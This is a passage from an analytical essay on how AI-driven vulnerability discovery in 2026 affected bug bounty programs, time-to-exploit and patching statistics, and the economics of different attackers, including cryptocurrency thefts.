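Google's separate open-source program had paid between $100 and $31,337 per flaw. In March, Google began to require stronger proof for some reports, such as a reproduction in its testing system. The rule concerned the quality of the evidence, although CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) described it as a refusal to accept AI-generated submissions. The rule evidently wasn't enough, because on October 1 Google stopped taking new reports of flaws in its open-source products, saying that the vast majority of automated submissions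 were invalid (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). The program still accepts reports about its supply chain, meaning ways to tamper with the code before it reaches users. Google plans an update in the first quarter of 2027.

Apple limited how many reports each researcher can have open at once. It confirmed the limit in August 2026 and told the Financial Times that researchers could easily ask for an increase, according to 9to5Mac. Apple hasn't disclosed the limit, but researchers who reach it reportedly have to wait 30 days before filing again, according to eSecurity Planet's *Apple Caps Open Bug-Bounty Reports After Surge in Unvalidated AI Findings*.

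The claim that Apple paused its whole bounty program is wrong. It may come from confusing the new limit with an existing rule that lets Apple stop processing a person's reports for 180 days if they repeatedly submit ineligible ones. Even then, Apple will look at a report with clear proof of the bug.

The limit stopped at least one serious report. The startup Bynario used ChatGPT to find more than 50 bugs in Apple's Mac software in three weeks, but reached the limit after sending Apple five reports in 2026. It then couldn't report an exploit that could give an attacker unrestricted access to a Mac, according to MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026). Apple contacted Bynario after the Financial Times took up the case.

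Apple pays nothing to a researcher who isn't first, so a 30-day wait matters more when others are searching the same code. At RAND's loss rate of 0.145 a year, the chance that someone else discloses a given flaw within 30 days is about 1%. At the illustrative rate of 2 a year used earlier for AI-assisted searching, it is 15%.

### Paying for proof and patches

Google now tells Chrome researchers that the best reports are short and contain little more than a way to reproduce the flaw. Apple goes further with Target Flags, markers built into its systems that researchers can capture to prove how much control an exploit has gained. Apple can check a captured flag automatically, which makes reports easier to screen, and it pays without waiting for a fix. If a check cost $5 instead of $300 (again an illustration), a software maker whose reports were 98% junk would spend only $250 on checks per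 valid report.

Apple doesn't offer flags for every kind of flaw, though, and other proof is becoming easier to produce. Stenberg writes in *ignore the slop* that a reproducer, once a complicated part of a researcher's work, now takes "just a prompt or two". A reproducer proves that a program misbehaves, but someone still has to judge whether the misbehavior matters. In November 2026 Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities, all with reproducers. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg reports that his team confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs and one was completely wrong. Ordinary bugs made up 80% of the batch, compared with an average of about 43% of the reports curl had received earlier in the year. However, curl had also become stricter about what it calls a vulnerability.

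Google is also encouraging researchers to include patches, but it pays much less for patches than for exploits. Chrome's FAQ lists a bonus of $500 to $2,000 for a patch that Google uses. Many of Anthropic's reports to curl came with suggested patches. A few were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to work out the fix. Makers have therefore moved further toward paying for proof than for repairs, even though several say they can't keep up with repairs.

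### Will makers still need outsiders?

A software maker that can run AI models itself has less reason to pay outsiders to do it. One of Google's AI agents has found more than 500 flaws of a single type in the company's own web apps, according to *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026). Mozilla's 271 Firefox flaws also came from its own search. Suppose a maker's own search would soon have found 80% of the flaws that outsiders report. If it pays $2,000 per flaw reported, it spends an average of $10,000 for each one it would have missed.

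This helps to explain why Google cut its base rates and why, according to Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million*, it now favors flaws that are hard for automated tools to find. But outsiders still find flaws that software makers miss, as XBOW did in Chrome. Apple credited more AI tools and labs in its iOS 26.6 update than 9to5Mac had seen in any earlier release. Small projects such as curl can't afford large searches of their own. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher using the company's scanner reported a flaw that Stenberg calls one of the worst in curl in a long time. Curl paid nothing for the report, but Anthropic presumably benefits from the publicity.

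In-house search seems to be replacing outsiders for common flaws, while leaving room for those who can build a full exploit chain or find what the usual tools miss. Companies may also become choosier about which researchers they work with. Hale (2026) reported in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* that GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, split its bounty into a public and a private program in July. Newcomers without a record of good reports may find it harder to have their findings considered. None of this can be measured yet, because Google's total for 2026 isn't out and software makers don't regularly publish what share of their flaws outsiders found.

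### Do closed programs send sellers to brokers?

Most of the reports that software makers have turned away would be worthless to a broker because they are wrong or describe minor flaws. Curl's experience also suggests that many researchers will report flaws without being paid. The risk is that the few who have something a broker would buy, such as a Mac exploit or a reliable link in a browser exploit chain, will sell it instead. Selling becomes more attractive if a program delays them or cuts their reward by 90%. Bynario had such an exploit and still tried to get it to Apple, but a company that wants customers isn't typical of everyone who finds flaws.

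No public figures show that researchers have moved to brokers in response to the changes of 2026. Brokers don't publish how many exploits researchers offer them. When a researcher starts selling to brokers, the only sign in a bounty program is that their reports stop, which could also happen because they changed jobs or found nothing more. Better evidence would include brokers' submission counts before and after a change such as Google's cut to Chrome rewards, or an anonymous survey asking researchers who had earned large bounties what they did with their next exploit.

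## How fast flaws are exploited and how fast they are patched

A bug report protects nobody until the software maker releases a fix and users install it. Attackers can strike at any time before that, and published figures for how quickly they do so differ by months. For 2025, one firm estimated that the first attack came a week before the patch on average. Another found that the typical exploited flaw had been public for four months before the first sign of an attack. These figures can both be right, because the first is measured from the patch's release and the second from when the flaw became public.

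### Where each clock starts and stops

The first part of time-to-patch, the wait for a fix, is usually short once a flaw is public. *Think Fast* (Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan, 2020) examined 60 flaws from 2018 and 2019 for Mandiant, a firm that investigates break-ins and is now owned by Google. In 59% of cases the maker released a patch on the day of disclosure, and the average delay was about nine days. A single Windows flaw that went unpatched for five months added about two and a half days to that average. The average excludes the time between a private report and disclosure, which was 37 days for Copy Fail.

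Time-to-exploit is easier to get wrong because many databases measure it from the date a flaw's entry appears in CVE, the public catalog of known vulnerabilities. That can be long after the flaw became public. Suppose a maker announces and patches a flaw on January 1, attackers first use it on February 1, and CVE publishes its entry on March 1. The attack came 31 days after the patch, but anyone counting from the CVE entry would record a time-to-exploit of minus 28 days and might wrongly call the flaw a zero-day.

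Jericho (2026), in *Zero Day Clock*, says such errors are frequent. The post criticizes a website of the same name, whose chart shows time-to-exploit falling from 2.3 years to 1.6 days in eight years. The site measures the time to a confirmed attack on one page and the time until an exploit becomes available on another. The chart begins in 2018, when few organizations kept systematic records of attacks. The site also counted 320 zero-days in 2024, while the database Jericho works on had 89 and Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), who track zero-days for Google, had 78. Jericho's employer sells a competing database, but the gap between 320 and 78 is too large to be explained by rivalry.

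### How Mandiant's average fell below zero

Mandiant publishes the best-known series. It counts from the release of a patch to the first attack that investigators know of.

| Period | Mean time-to-exploit | Flaws in sample | Share that were zero-days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018–19 | 63 days | 60 | 58% |
| 2020 to early 2021 | 44 days | – | – |
| 2021–22 | 32 days | 246 | 61% to 62% |
| 2023 | 5 days | 138 | 70% |
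| 2024 | −1 day | – | – |
| 2025 | −7 days (estimate) | – | – |

The two oldest averages come from Rigby's *Time-To-Exploit*, the next two from Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*, and the last two from Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026). The first zero-day share comes from Metrick and colleagues, and the others come from CPO Magazine's *Mandiant*.

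The average covers only flaws that attackers have used, so it says nothing about how soon they will exploit a typical new flaw, if they ever do. It also mixes two groups. Let *z* be the share of zero-days, *L* the average number of days by which attacks on them came before the patch, and *N* the average number of days after the patch for the other flaws. Then

*mean time-to-exploit = (1 − z)N − zL*

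If *N* is 30 days and *L* is 20, for example, the mean is 0 with 60% zero-days and −5 with 70%. The mean drops by five days even though nobody in either group attacked any sooner. Better investigation can also lower the mean, because tracing a zero-day back to an earlier victim increases *L*.

Mandiant counted zero-days from the start, so a later decision to include them doesn't explain its negative numbers. Zero-days made up most of its sample in 2018–19, and *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends*, posted by the Google community manager matthewnichols (2024), describes the zero-day majority in 2023 as consistent with past analyses. The means for 2024 and 2025 must also include zero-days, because an attack that follows the patch can't produce a negative number. Some doubt remains about the 63-day average because Metrick and colleagues don't give it. It may cover a slightly different set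 of flaws or leave out extreme cases.

Extreme cases could explain much of the early decline. Metrick and colleagues' sample included at least two flaws that attackers first used in 2019, many years after the patches came out. For example, one flaw with an eight-year wait would add 49 days to the average of 60 flaws. The samples for 2021–22 and 2023 contained only flaws disclosed in those years, so they couldn't include such a long wait. Mandiant published its analysis of 2023 in October 2024, too early to count any flaw from 2023 that attackers first used in 2025.

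Attackers exploited N-days, the flaws they first used after a patch, about as quickly in 2023 as in 2018–19, even though the mean fell from 63 days to 5 over that period. Metrick and colleagues' percentages imply that attackers used about 29% of the roughly 25 N-days in the 2018–19 sample within a week of the patch and 64% within a month. For the 41 N-days of 2023, CPO Magazine reports 29% and 56%. These samples are small, and the magazine also reports that attacks on N-days were faster in 2023 than in the years just before. Still, the comparison suggests that the mean fell mainly because zero-days became more common and very long waits disappeared from the data.

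AI probably did not cause the negative averages, because the models that write exploits reliably arrived in 2026. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which announced the −7 figure, also states that Mandiant does not regard 2025 as the year when breaches were the direct result of AI.

Patching is still useful when the average time-to-exploit is negative, because that figure covers only the first attack on each flaw, and most victims may come later. In 2025 at least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint before there was a patch, and Help Net Security reports that three more groups exploited it afterward. An organization that installed the patch promptly could still have avoided attacks by those three.

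### VulnCheck's falling median

VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) covers 495 flaws that the company added to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities between January and June. The median time from the publication of the CVE entry to the earliest evidence of an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026.

| First evidence of an attack | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
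| --- | --- | --- |
| On or before publication | 29.0% | 23.4% |
| 1 to 31 days after | 9.0% | 15.2% |
| 32 to 365 days after | 25.8% | 31.5% |
| More than a year after | 36.2% | 29.9% |

(VulnCheck's chart doesn't label the older set of counts, but they fit the share and the median that the company reports for 2025.)

The share of the flaws that attackers had used within a month of publication barely changed, from 38.0% in 2025 to 38.6% in early 2026. Within that group, fewer attacks came on or before publication and more came shortly after. The median fell because flaws more than a year old made up a smaller part of the list. This may partly reflect growth in the number of new flaws. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the number of new CVE entries grew by 45% from one half-year to the next. With more new flaws to choose from, attackers would use more of them even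 if they took just as long over each one.

The same list of flaws can produce a mean like Mandiant's and a median like VulnCheck's. If five flaws were first attacked at −300, −5, 80, 90 and 100 days, the mean would be −7 days and the median 80. The −300 could be a zero-day that a spy agency used for ten months. It lowers the mean by 60 days but affects the median no more than a zero-day used for a single day.

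The real lists also differ in which flaws they include. A third of VulnCheck's flaws were in content management systems, the software behind many websites, and many of those were in WordPress add-ons. The three flaws that Mandiant's investigators saw most often in 2025 were all zero-days in large companies' servers. VulnCheck also includes old flaws that attackers have only now begun to use. Its figures are probably more useful to someone who runs a small website, while Mandiant's show more of what well-funded attackers do.

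Other firms report different figures. TechRadar's *Forget zero-days* describes a dataset in which over 80% of exploited flaws were N-days and the average time-to-exploit had fallen from 745 days to 44 in about six years. Rapid7 (2026), a security vendor, measures the time until the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) adds a flaw to its catalog. Its median for 2025 was 5.0 days, down from 8.5. CISA doesn't publish the date of the first attack, as Jericho points out, so Rapid7's figure partly measures how quickly the agency updates its catalog.

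All these series show a decline, though most are least reliable in their earliest years. They are reasonable evidence that attackers now often exploit flaws within days of publication, but none can be used to project a rate of acceleration into 2027.

### How long users take to install a patch

Verizon's 2026 breach report contains the largest recent study of patch installation, covering more than 13,000 organizations. It tracks the flaws in CISA's catalog, which have the strongest case for urgent patching. Organizations fully fixed 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, according to CyberScoop. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. Another 58% of the flaws were partly fixed, and 16% were not addressed at all (Blizine, 2026).

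Security companies supplied some of the data. Tenable, which sells tools for finding unpatched machines, contributed figures on both exploitation and patching, according to its *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026). Its customers are presumably better at patching than organizations that don't check, so organizations overall could be worse at it than these figures suggest.

Organizations fully fixed only 26% of these flaws, so the 43-day median must describe something narrower than all of them, perhaps only the cases that ended in a full fix. A flaw patched on 990 of an organization's 1,000 machines counts as only partly fixed, so the 26% may understate how many machines were safe. Anyone calculating a typical patching time must also decide how to count machines that are still unpatched when the data end. RAND faced the same problem with exploits that were still secret. Cyentia,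 a firm that analyzes security data, warns that most such averages can only be estimates and that publishers rarely explain how they calculated them.

Organizations slowed down even though they were doing more. They dealt with 63.7 million instances of vulnerabilities proactively, about 30% more than the year before, according to Security Point Break (2026). But total instances rose 78%, from 296 million to 527 million, and organizations had 50% more flaws from CISA's catalog to patch. CPO Magazine (2026) notes that Verizon's data end in October 2025, before the surge of AI-found flaws. If staff were already falling behind then, more patches in 2026 would probably lengthen the delay, unless AI also helps test and install them.

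Fixing times for websites have been steadier. *The find-fix asymmetry* (xm4ch1ne, 2026) quotes the testing company Edgescan's average time to fix serious flaws in web applications, which was 54.81 days in 2025 and has stayed between about 48 and 76 days since 2019. It plots this against Mandiant's series and concludes that attackers have had the advantage since the lines crossed in about 2020. The comparison doesn't support that conclusion, because Mandiant measures when a flaw is first used against anyone, while Edgescan measures how long an average flaw stays open. The lines would cross even if each first attack hit only one organization and the rest still had months to fix the flaw.

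Official deadlines are now much shorter than the time patching actually takes. VulnCheck describes a 2026 CISA directive that recommends patching in as little as three days, depending on factors such as whether attackers are already using the flaw and whether they can automate the attack. The median patching time that Verizon reports is 14 times as long as that three-day deadline.

### AI-found flaws that are waiting for a fix

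Users can't install a patch that doesn't exist yet, and AI models have been finding flaws faster than makers can fix them. In May 2026 Anthropic published a ledger for Project Glasswing, the program through which it first shared Claude Mythos Preview. Garrity, who has tracked the results for VulnCheck, gives these counts:

| Stage | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Findings that Anthropic reported | 23,019 |
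| Entries in its public ledger | 1,611 |
| Findings with a published CVE entry | 126 |
| Findings past Anthropic's own disclosure deadline | More than 150 |

Probably fewer than 22,893 vulnerabilities are still open. Some findings will turn out to be duplicates, ordinary bugs or mistakes, as they did in Firefox and curl, and makers fix many flaws without requesting a CVE number. When Garrity wrote, Anthropic had not added to the ledger since its launch, so any later fixes are missing from it. The overdue findings are better evidence of a backlog, because each has passed a date that Anthropic set for itself, though some of these may also have patches that nobody has recorded.

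How long a backlog lasts depends largely on staffing. Mozilla had more than 100 people to help with its surge of fixes in April, while security reports to curl already fill almost all of Stenberg's working days.

A small shortage of staff can create a long wait. Suppose a project receives 100 genuine reports a month and can fix 60 (both numbers are illustrative). After a year, 480 flaws are waiting, and if the developers fix them in order, a newly reported one waits eight months. At RAND's loss rate of 0.145 a year, the chance that someone else finds and discloses that flaw during the wait is about 9%. At the illustrative rate of 2 a year for AI-assisted searching, it is 74%. Developers can lower the risk by fixing the most dangerous flaws first, but they have to read all the reports to identify them.

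When software makers clear their backlog of flaws quickly, administrators have more patches to install. Attackers can also use each patch to find the flaw it fixes, and models can turn some patches into exploits within a day. A maker that releases 400 fixes at once therefore removes 400 possible zero-days, but leaves them as N-days (publicly known flaws) on every machine that hasn't updated.

### How much exposure each delay adds

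One way to compare these delays is to count machine-days, where one machine-day is one vulnerable machine exposed to attack for one day. Suppose owners patch half of the remaining vulnerable machines every *T* days. The share still vulnerable *t* days after the patch is *2^(−t/T)*. If attacks begin on day *s*, the exposure per machine is the sum of that share over all the days that follow:

*exposure = (T / ln 2) × 2^(−s/T)*

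The natural logarithm of 2 is about 0.693, so with *T* = 30 the first factor is 43.3. If attackers begin before the patch, every machine is vulnerable for those extra days, so the exposure is the number of extra days plus *T / ln 2*. The values of *T* and *s* below are illustrative.

| Attacks begin | Half patched every 30 days | Half patched every 15 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 days after the patch | 21.6 | 5.4 |
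| 1 day after | 42.3 | 20.7 |
| 7 days before | 50.3 | 28.6 |

When attackers start on day 1 instead of day 30, exposure nearly doubles, from about 22 machine-days to 42. If owners patch twice as fast, it falls back to about 21.

Attackers who already start on day 1 would gain little from having an exploit ready the moment the patch appears, which raises exposure only from 42.3 to 43.3 machine-days. After that, exposure can grow only if attackers find the flaw before the patch or owners take longer to install it. If Verizon's medians are used as rough values of *T*, the slowdown in patching from 32 to 43 days raises exposure from 45 to 61 machine-days for attacks that start on day 1. Those 16 extra machine-days are twice what attackers gain in the table by starting a week before the patch instead of a day after it.

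Exposure should be counted from the day attackers can first learn of the fix, which may be before users can install it. For Copy Fail, attackers could learn of the fix at least 28 days before users could install it. If they had worked out the flaw on the first day, each machine would have been exposed for those 28 days, plus the 43 machine-days that follow when *T* is 30. Getting finished fixes to users on that first day would then have prevented 28 machine-days of exposure, compared with 22 from halving the installation time.

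The formula assumes that every owner patches eventually. If 10% never do and attacks start on day 1, exposure over one year is 74 machine-days per machine, 36 of which come from the machines that are never patched. Halving the patching time for everyone else then reduces the total to 55, a cut of about a quarter instead of a half. Counting machine-days also gives every machine equal weight, although attackers choose their targets and one forgotten gateway can matter more than a thousand laptops. The criminals who took over the Coruna kit needed only iPhones whose owners had not updated them for about two years, and a faster patch would have made no difference to those owners.

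## Which attackers gain when exploits become cheap

An unpatched machine is in danger only if someone thinks it is worth attacking, and attackers generally use the cheapest reliable way in, which may be a stolen password. Cheaper exploits therefore help most those attackers who had no other affordable way in, and help little when an attacker's main difficulty is something else, such as finding victims who will pay.

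### How attackers get in now

In Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), 31% of breaches began with an exploit, 16% with phishing, 13% with abuse of login credentials, and 6% with pretexting, in which the attacker invents a story to win the victim's trust. A year earlier, 20% began with an exploit and 22% with credential abuse. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) attributes the change to slow patching, since the data end before the 2026 AI models appeared.

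These figures cover only the first step of each breach. Attackers abused credentials at some stage in 39% of breaches, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026). Intruders who gained greater privileges on a system did so without exploiting a vulnerability in 83% of cases. Most of these intruders would have little use for a cheaper exploit that raises privileges.

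Criminals can also buy access that someone else has already gained. Rapid7's *Initial Access Brokers have Shifted to High-Value Targets and Premium Pricing* (2026) tracks asking prices for access to company networks, most often through remote-desktop or VPN connections. The average asking price was $2,726 in 2024 and $113,275 in the second half of 2025. The jump is weak evidence of a change in typical prices, because Rapid7 had added two forums to its sample and one had far higher prices than the rest. On the other new forum, RAMP, the average was about $6,400.

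If access sells for $2,726 per network, a criminal would have to break into 37 networks with a $100,000 exploit before it cost less than buying access. A $2,000 exploit would cost less from the first network. But some access sellers use exploits themselves. Fuentes and Ding's *The Rise and Imminent Fall of the N-Day Exploit Market*, a Trend Micro study of criminal forums in 2019 and 2020, describes a seller who had used an exploit to get into two banks and was offering access for $1,200 and $1,500. Cheaper exploits could therefore also lower the price of access for criminals who never use an exploit themselves.

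Governments buy access too. China's security and police ministries paid the contractor i-Soon $10,000 to $75,000 per hacked inbox, according to the Department of Justice's *Sealed Indictment* of i-Soon staff. A Chinese Embassy spokesperson suggested that the allegations were a "smear", Fortune (2025) reported. i-Soon advertised an arsenal of zero-days, but the methods prosecutors describe in detail are mainly phishing and password cracking. These methods often failed. Phishing emails to more than 100 accounts at the US Defense Intelligence Agency failed. A former employee's attempt to break into about 63 accounts at the Commerce Department and its trade agency also failed, partly because the trade agency required a second proof of identity at login.

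Documents leaked from i-Soon give prices for larger jobs. Data from Vietnam's economy ministry cost $55,000 and access to a Vietnamese traffic police site cost $15,000, according to Dark Reading's *iSoon's Secret APT Status Exposes China's Foreign Hacking Machinations* (2024). The analyst Dakota Cary took the low prices as a sign that many contractors were competing for the work. He also told The Record that the prices reflected the targets' poor security.

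At i-Soon's rates, a contractor who bought a $100,000 exploit would have to break into two to ten mailboxes to recover the price, not counting wages. Phishing was the obvious choice where it worked, so a cheap exploit would have helped most with accounts that phishing failed to open.

### What criminals ask and offer for exploits

Most data on criminal exploit prices come from forum posts. The security company Kaspersky (2024) found 547 listings to buy or sell exploits between January 2023 and September 2024. In *Dark Deals*, two of its researchers, Pavlovskaia and Belousov (2024), analyzed 414 of these listings, up to May 2024, in more detail. Fuentes and Ding looked at both what buyers offered and what sellers asked.

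| Type of exploit | Price | Kind of price | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any N-day | About $2,000 | Buyers' bids, 2019–20 | Fuentes and Ding |
| Any zero-day | Over $10,000 | Buyers' bids, 2019–20 | Fuentes and Ding |
| Runs the attacker's code remotely | About $100,000 on average | Listings, 2023–24 | Kaspersky |
| Raises privileges | About $60,000 on average | Listings, 2023–24 | Kaspersky |
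| Raises privileges on Windows, zero-day | $60,000 to $250,000 | Asking prices, 2023–24 | Pavlovskaia and Belousov |
| Raises privileges on Windows, already disclosed | $500 to $10,000 | Asking prices, 2023–24 | Pavlovskaia and Belousov |

None of these is a confirmed sale price. Kaspersky's two averages rest on just over 20 listings, and it warns that some offers are fake and that many deals probably happen in private. Fraud is evidently a common worry, since most exploit sellers insist on an escrow agent, who holds the buyer's money until the goods arrive. The table also can't show whether prices rose from 2019 to 2024, because it compares bids for one mix of exploits with asking prices for another.

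Mixing bids and asking prices can also exaggerate how fast an exploit loses value. Fuentes and Ding describe the price of an exploit for Zyxel storage devices as falling from $20,000 to $2,000 in six months in 2020, but the first figure was a seller's asking price and the second was the most a would-be buyer said he would pay. Their better example is a Windows N-day advertised at $10,000 in December 2018 and $5,000 two months later.

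### How many victims an exploit needs

A criminal who pays for an exploit has to earn the price back from victims:

*victims needed = price of exploit / profit per victim*

Profit here means the money left after every cost of the attack except the exploit. If an attacker makes a profit of $5,000 per victim (an illustrative figure), they need 20 victims to cover the price of a $100,000 exploit, but only one to cover a $2,000 exploit.

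A program for managing dental offices might have only 15 vulnerable offices using it, each worth $5,000 to an attacker. An attacker who paid $100,000 for an exploit and broke into all 15 would lose $25,000. With a $2,000 exploit, the attacker would be $3,000 ahead after the first office. A drop in exploit prices can therefore make obscure software worth attacking, even if its quality hasn't changed.

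The price of an exploit was already a small obstacle to attacking richer victims. In Verizon's data, 31% of ransomware victims paid, and the median payment was $139,875. If we crudely treat the median as the average, attackers would receive about $43,000 per victim before other costs, so a $100,000 exploit would pay for itself by the third victim.

Even a free exploit isn't worth using if finding the valuable files, negotiating and laundering the money cost more than the victim brings in. AI may lower those costs too, but that is a separate change from cheaper exploits, and it could matter more to criminals who attack small businesses.

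### What limits each kind of attacker

An intelligence service cares more about reaching a particular ministry or engineer than about the number of victims. Brokers offer millions for phone exploit chains, but the service can often use a cheaper exploit that it can afford to lose. *Edge Under Siege*, from Trend Micro's business-security arm TrendAI, lists offers by the broker Crowdfense of up to $100,000 for exploits against firewalls and gateways from makers such as Cisco and Fortinet.

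Spies also use N-days. One group began exploiting a flaw in Ivanti's remote-access gateways in mid-March 2025, about a month after the patch. TrendAI examined files leaked from the computer of a hacker it considers probably aligned with China. He had tools for attacking Ivanti gateways, had searched for such devices in South Korea, and used AI services to translate code between programming languages. His mix of free and custom tools suggested a limited budget.

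Intelligence services with limited budgets probably gain the most from cheaper exploits, since the richest could already afford what they needed. But a service still needs people to read what it steals, and one that is already behind on translating stolen messages won't gain much from a new exploit. Services also usually want to stay hidden, and AI has helped less with that.

Spyware firms depend on exploits more than the other attackers in this section, because their customers want to get into phones that are hard to enter any other way. A firm can spread the cost of one exploit chain over many customers. Cheaper exploits would help new firms enter the market. But firms would also have to replace exploits more often, which could use up the savings, as in the earlier example of a six-month life and a tenfold drop in cost. They also need full chains against hardened phones, and nobody has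 published evidence of a large drop in the cost of those.

Ransomware groups have less need for new exploits because they can buy access to victims' networks. According to Help Net Security, stolen credentials let them concentrate on moving through the network and extorting the victim. If a crew only has the staff for ten extortions a month, cheaper access raises its profit on those ten but doesn't let it carry out more. Because 69% of victims refuse to pay, the crew may gain more by choosing victims more carefully than by breaking into more networks. Cheaper exploits would add more victims if AI also took over the later steps.

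Unskilled attackers could already afford exploits. Fuentes and Ding found exploits for Microsoft Word and Excel at $35, and subscriptions to tools that build malicious documents from $60 a month. These buyers often lacked the knowledge to use them. In 2019, one forum user found a website with a flaw disclosed 20 years earlier but had to ask how to exploit it. A model that explains each step would have helped that person more than a lower price would.

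That help may not make beginners much more dangerous than existing criminals. When attackers in Verizon's data used AI to write malware, the typical technique already had 55 known examples, and fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved rare techniques. Most of those observations predate the models that write exploits reliably, so they are a poor guide to what an unskilled attacker could do at the end of 2026. Beginners still have to turn access into money without getting caught.

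### Organizations that patch slowly

If small and obscure targets become worth attacking, organizations that relied on being overlooked have the most to lose. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, call them "trailing-edge organizations". They run old software, have few security staff and install patches late. In a UK government survey they cite, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing updates within two weeks. Murphy and Stone think spending so little on security could seem rational while skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets.

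They expect AI to undermine this calculation in two ways. First, attacks would take less labor and skill, because an AI agent can run much of an attack unsupervised and can coach people without training. It also leaves fewer of the habits and reused tools that investigators use to identify attackers, so more people may risk an attack. Second, attacks would come faster, because AI can turn a published patch into an exploit, look for similar flaws nearby and find machines that run the affected software. A slow organization would then be unsafe even if it matched the patching times of the best defenders in 2025.

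The paper builds on a 2019 model by Garfinkel and Dafoe. When both sides invest little, more investment tends to help attackers, because the defender has probably missed whatever flaw the attacker finds. When both invest heavily, more investment tends to help defenders, who can eventually find nearly every flaw in a system that doesn't change. Murphy and Stone object that many organizations won't invest that heavily.

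Their main evidence is two attacks from 2017. The WannaCry ransomware spread through Windows machines two months after Microsoft had released a patch. It caused more than $4 billion in losses, though victims paid the attackers only about $250,000. At the credit agency Equifax, staff began patching a flaw at once but missed one old web application. Attackers got in through that application two months later and stole records on about 148 million Americans.

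WannaCry and the Equifax breach both show how much damage a missing patch can do, but neither is an example of an obscure organization losing its protection because attacks became cheaper. WannaCry spread by itself, so each additional victim cost the attackers almost nothing, years before AI could help. Equifax was not obscure, since it was a national credit agency with a security staff. WannaCry also caused losses thousands of times larger than the attackers' income, so the break-even calculation, which predicts who might attack, can badly understate the harm if they do.

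Obscurity may also have been weak protection for small organizations. Small and medium-sized businesses account for 7,152 of the more than 22,000 breaches in Verizon's 2026 data, or nearly a third. That share depends partly on which cases Verizon's contributors see, and it doesn't measure the risk to any one business. But criminals were clearly attacking many small organizations before the 2026 models arrived.

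There were many more vulnerable companies than attacks, so Murphy and Stone infer that a shortage of skilled people limited the number of attacks. Attackers may instead have held back to avoid provoking governments. Murphy and Stone reply that restraint gets harder to coordinate as attackers multiply, and that attackers can't predict the damage they will do. The group blamed for the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, for example, said it hadn't meant to cause fuel shortages. Their reply is reasonable for attacks on pipelines, but fear of governments probably never did much to protect small businesses such as dental offices.

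The paper assumed that models would keep improving and that criminals would be able to get models that help them. Both assumptions have held up well, and criminals can now get that help from open-weight models such as Kimi K3.

Murphy and Stone are less convincing when they argue that slow organizations will benefit little from AI defenses. They concede that AI could keep an inventory of a company's machines, which might have revealed Equifax's forgotten application, but argue that fitting such tools to each company's systems takes time and money. That is probably true for a factory with decades of custom software. But a small business that rents nearly all its software from a large cloud provider has much less to patch, and it benefits when the provider improves its defenses. Murphy and Stone don't estimate how many organizations are in each position, or how many more attacks to expect.

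### Cryptocurrency theft as a test

Cryptocurrency projects offer a way to check the break-even argument, because the possible reward is public. Many projects keep money in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer it automatically. An attacker can often read the code and see how much the contract holds. A flaw may also affect only one project, so the attacker can't spread the cost over many victims. If the chance of success is *p*, an attack is worth trying when

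*p × amount held > cost of the attempt*

If an attack has, for example, a 10% chance of success, spending $10,000 on it makes sense only if the contract holds more than $100,000. If AI cuts the cost to $1,000, contracts holding more than $10,000 become targets. Thefts would probably become more common and typically smaller.

The figures for 2026 roughly fit. According to zkSecurity's *The Year Finding and Exploiting Bugs Became Cheap*, PeckShield, a firm that tracks such thefts, counted 16 hacks in January, 15 in February and 20 in March, then about 40 in each of the next three months and a record 50 in August. Losses in August were $136 million, an average of $2.7 million per hack and about half of July's total.

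The rise in the number of hacks is better evidence than the drop in losses, because a single large theft can dominate a month's total. zkSecurity gives no count of hacks for July, so the average loss per hack can't be calculated. It writes that exploits of smaller projects are "increasing exponentially" but doesn't break the hacks down by size. It also cites the data company CoinGecko's count of 245 incidents and $3.63 billion in losses from January 2025 to July 2026. PeckShield counted about 170 hacks in the first half of 2026 alone, so the two firms probably use different definitions, and combining their figures wouldn't give a reliable trend.

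Some individual cases fit the argument more closely. zkSecurity audits software based on zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. Few attackers understood this code, and the projects often held less money than simpler targets. The first two known exploits of live systems of this kind happened in 2026. Friendly hackers used one to rescue about $1.5 million, and attackers used the other to take 5 ether, a very small sum for such thefts. The same setup mistake caused both, and zkSecurity says a very simple prompt can detect it. In June, attackers twice took about $2.2 million from Aztec Connect, a service its developers had already retired.

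None of this proves that the attackers used AI. The number of hacks doubled in April, the month Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but only selected companies and developers had access to that model. Other models, copying of successful attacks, or changes in how much money projects held may have contributed to the increase. PeckShield's counts, as zkSecurity reports them, also don't separate software exploits from thefts that used stolen keys. zkSecurity sells audits and an AI auditing tool, so it has a commercial reason to emphasize the danger.

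Even if AI did cause the increase, other industries would probably see a smaller one. Someone who exploits a smart contract can often take the money in the same step, but a criminal who hacks a dental office still has to find something worth stealing or persuade the owner to pay.

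## Whether cheaper discovery has led to more attacks so far

Models that find and exploit flaws cheaply arrived during 2026, so the year is a first test of their effect on attacks. If cheap discovery mostly helps attackers, they should have exploited many more flaws than before, including many more zero-days. If attackers were short of something other than flaws, such as staff or profitable victims, the number of published flaws could rise sharply without much change in attacks.

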